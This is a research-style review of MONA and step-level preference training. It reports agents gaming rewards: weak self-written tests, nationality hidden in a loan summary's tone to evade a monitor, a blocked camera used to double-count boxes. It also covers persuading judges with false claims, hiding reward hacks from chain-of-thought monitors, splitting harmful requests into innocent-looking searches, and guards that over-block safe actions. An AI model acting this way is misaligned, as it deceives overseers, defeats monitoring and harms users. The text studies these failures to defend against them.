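The dinar trick is an example of multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not be enough individually. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises only

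r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods received the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier steps.

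In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this instruction affected what it explored.

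In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing, because the agent had hidden the information in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and its performance did not fall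 sharply when nationality was changed.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned only one step ahead never learned this trick, and it became more likely as the planning horizon grew. With noise added to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons produced good behaviour without the trick.

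The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

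MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results. The agent can still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The paper cites Richard Ngo's objection that a model may still pursue long-term plans that its training doesn't directly reward.

### Consequences for preference pairs

Farquhar and colleagues used policy gradients and value iteration rather than preference pairs, so any conclusion about DPO is an inference. The loss for a pair of single actions has no term for later rewards, which makes it short-sighted in the way MONA requires. Whether the loss also removes the incentive for multi-step tricks depends on how the developer labelled the pair.

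Labelling steps by rollout results brings the incentive back. In another test on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model complete the task. The agent learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summary, and the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. IPR's fixed scorer plays the same role as this frozen model. A reward model trained on rollout results has the same problem, even though it runs no rollouts when it scores an action. MONA therefore rules out approval based on the observed consequences of an action.

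A judge that reads the whole trajectory before labelling a step may likewise approve the currency switch because the order went through. To keep outcomes out of the label, the judge has to score the action before seeing what follows.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by safety. In one of the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help. This is restrictive, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than making one. In their main experiments, the overseer instead predicts how useful an action would be if the agent carried on, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. Letting the agent finish the task in a simulator and scoring the result loses most of the benefit.

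The length of the compared text also matters. DPO on whole trajectories with outcome labels creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, because a trick at the start gets credit for the result. Comparing segments falls between comparing whole trajectories and comparing single steps. The paper recommends making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, the length of SDPO's three-turn segments or HPL's action groups should depend on how much the judge can evaluate accurately, not on which length gives the best benchmark score.

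In CSO's ablation, the GAIA score fell when the preference pairs no longer had to pass an outcome check, which gives a rough idea of how much performance might be lost by relying on approval alone. But GAIA's check simply compares the agent's answer with a known one. Where the final check is easier to fool, some of the extra score from outcome labels may come from the agent fooling it.

### The judge as a target

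With approval labels, the weak point is the judge rather than the final check. Zhou and colleagues write in the SWEET-RL paper that a model judge can be distracted by the length and format of a reply. Choudhury's agent similarly exploited a learned reward model, and its reward rose while its success rate fell.

CSO's rubric shows how this could happen with a step judge. The careless $55 purchase in the earlier example scored 0.49, partly because the agent reasoned vaguely and ignored the price limit. Suppose the agent makes the same purchase but writes confidently that the lamp fits the customer's budget. If the judge accepts this claim, it might raise relevance from 0.25 to 0.75, use of information from 0 to 0.75 and reasoning from 0.5 to 1. The same purchase would then have a weighted score of 0.75, well above the 0.65 that CSO requires of a good alternative.

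Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. A fixed set of preference pairs limits this risk because the agent cannot keep searching for the judge's weaknesses, but each new round of sampling and judging gives it another chance to find them.

An outcome check helps when it measures what the judge got wrong. It would reject the $55 purchase in dollars, however persuasive the reasoning, but would accept the same purchase in dinars, and then only the judge could keep the pair out of the training data. This problem occurs in GAIA, where an agent that copies a correct answer from the web passes the final check, and only the penalty for copying in CSO's rubric counts against it.

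Requiring both approval and a good outcome therefore makes a trick less likely to be rewarded, because it has to pass two different checks. The labels still depend on outcomes, though. Among the actions that the judge wrongly approves, the outcome check will keep those that also exploit a flaw in that check. Some researchers deliberately show overseers what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues cite a method by Liang and colleagues that uses simulated outcomes to reduce sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Hindsight should improve the labels for flattering answers that cause harm later, but it made the labels worse for the loan agent's hidden signals.

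### Training what the agent writes

An agent's action usually includes its written reasoning, which is often much longer than the command, so training on a step-level pair can change the reasoning more than the command. This matters for oversight because people and monitoring programs read the reasoning to find out what an agent is trying to do.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

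Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking also became 26 per cent more common. If hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones increased from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, which ended the direct pressure on it, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

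*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, similarly reports that agents under strong pressure on their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions there while continuing to hack rewards at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept somewhat worse performance and leave the reasoning free of such pressure to keep it useful for detecting misbehaviour.

Both results come from reinforcement learning, so it is only an inference that preference pairs would do the same. A simple example shows how they could. Suppose the shopping agent applies the filter 50 per cent of the time, switches to dinars and says why 40 per cent of the time (the open switch), and switches without saying why 10 per cent of the time (the silent switch). A developer builds preference pairs that favour the filter over the open switch, because the judge catches the open switch. In a policy with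 one adjustable number per action, training to a margin of 2 raises the filter to 85 per cent and lowers the open switch to 9 per cent and the silent switch to 6. The agent now cheats much less often, but the silent share of its cheating has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. In a real network, where actions share weights, the silent switch could also become more likely than before training.

One precaution is to show the judge only the command and its context, and to leave the reasoning out of the loss. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure remains because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the command. Rewarding outcomes can also lead to hidden reasoning even when the reasoning itself is not penalised. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning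 nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still encoded it instead of stating it, probably because the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

Other developers train the reasoning on purpose. *ARMOR* (2025) applies step-level DPO to a model's analysis of possibly harmful requests. The model identifies the manipulation strategy and then the user's real intent, then judges whether the request is safe. GPT-4o scores each step against a known answer, and the method forms preference pairs from steps where the best and worst attempts differ by enough. These labels reward correct analysis instead of the absence of suspicious words, so they give the model less reason to write nothing. They don't guarantee that its later behaviour will follow from the analysis.

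### Unsafe actions as the dispreferred side

Step-level pairs can also teach an agent directly which actions to avoid. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that answer questions by searching. Such an agent can split a harmful request into searches that each look innocent, then combine the results into an answer that the underlying model would have refused to give.

To find these cases, they ran a tree search on harmful requests. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated how well each unfinished trajectory disguised its aim and how likely it was to succeed. In trajectories that ended in a harmful answer, they labelled the first risky action, later risky actions and the final answer as dispreferred. In trajectories that ended harmlessly, they did the same for the first action with a high risk rating. To produce the preferred examples, they prompted the original model to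 identify the risk and write a safer action in the same format. These labels combine outcomes and judgement, but the outcome is harm, so they penalise actions that lead to it.

Training used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for step-level DPO. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful, and the share of ordinary questions answered with an exact match. Safesearch is a reinforcement learning method that rewards safe final answers and safe queries. Query filtering blocks unsafe searches without training the agent.

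| Agent | Qwen 7B, harmful, % | Qwen 7B, exact match, % | Llama 8B, harmful, % | Llama 8B, exact match, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained search agent | 52.1 | 28.4 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| With query filtering | 43.5 | 28.7 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Search-R1 | 57.8 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 31.1 |
| Safesearch | 20.0 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| COMPASS | 18.0 | 35.3 | 14.6 | 34.1 |

Search-R1, which rewards only correct final answers to ordinary questions, made both agents more harmful. COMPASS made them much less harmful and more accurate, although the ordinary questions in its training data probably explain most of the gain. With the Qwen model, COMPASS's lead over Search-R1 in exact match comes entirely from Bamboogle, where it answered nine more of the 125 questions correctly. It was slightly behind on the other two sets.

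Imitating the safer actions without DPO also produced low harmful rates, but the agent did worse on ordinary questions. DPO on final answers alone reduced harm less than DPO on steps. COMPASS works partly by making the agent search less. On one set of harmful requests, the average number of steps fell from 4.99 to 2.58, and harmful searches were associated with more harmful answers.

Training against unsafe actions can also make an agent too cautious. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to identify unsafe steps before an agent executes them. After supervised fine-tuning, this guard was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, so the researchers added reinforcement learning to narrow the gap. If a guard with this bias labelled preference pairs, the agent would learn to avoid actions that it is allowed to take. The utility tests for COMPASS might not reveal this problem,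 because they consist of general factual questions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous.
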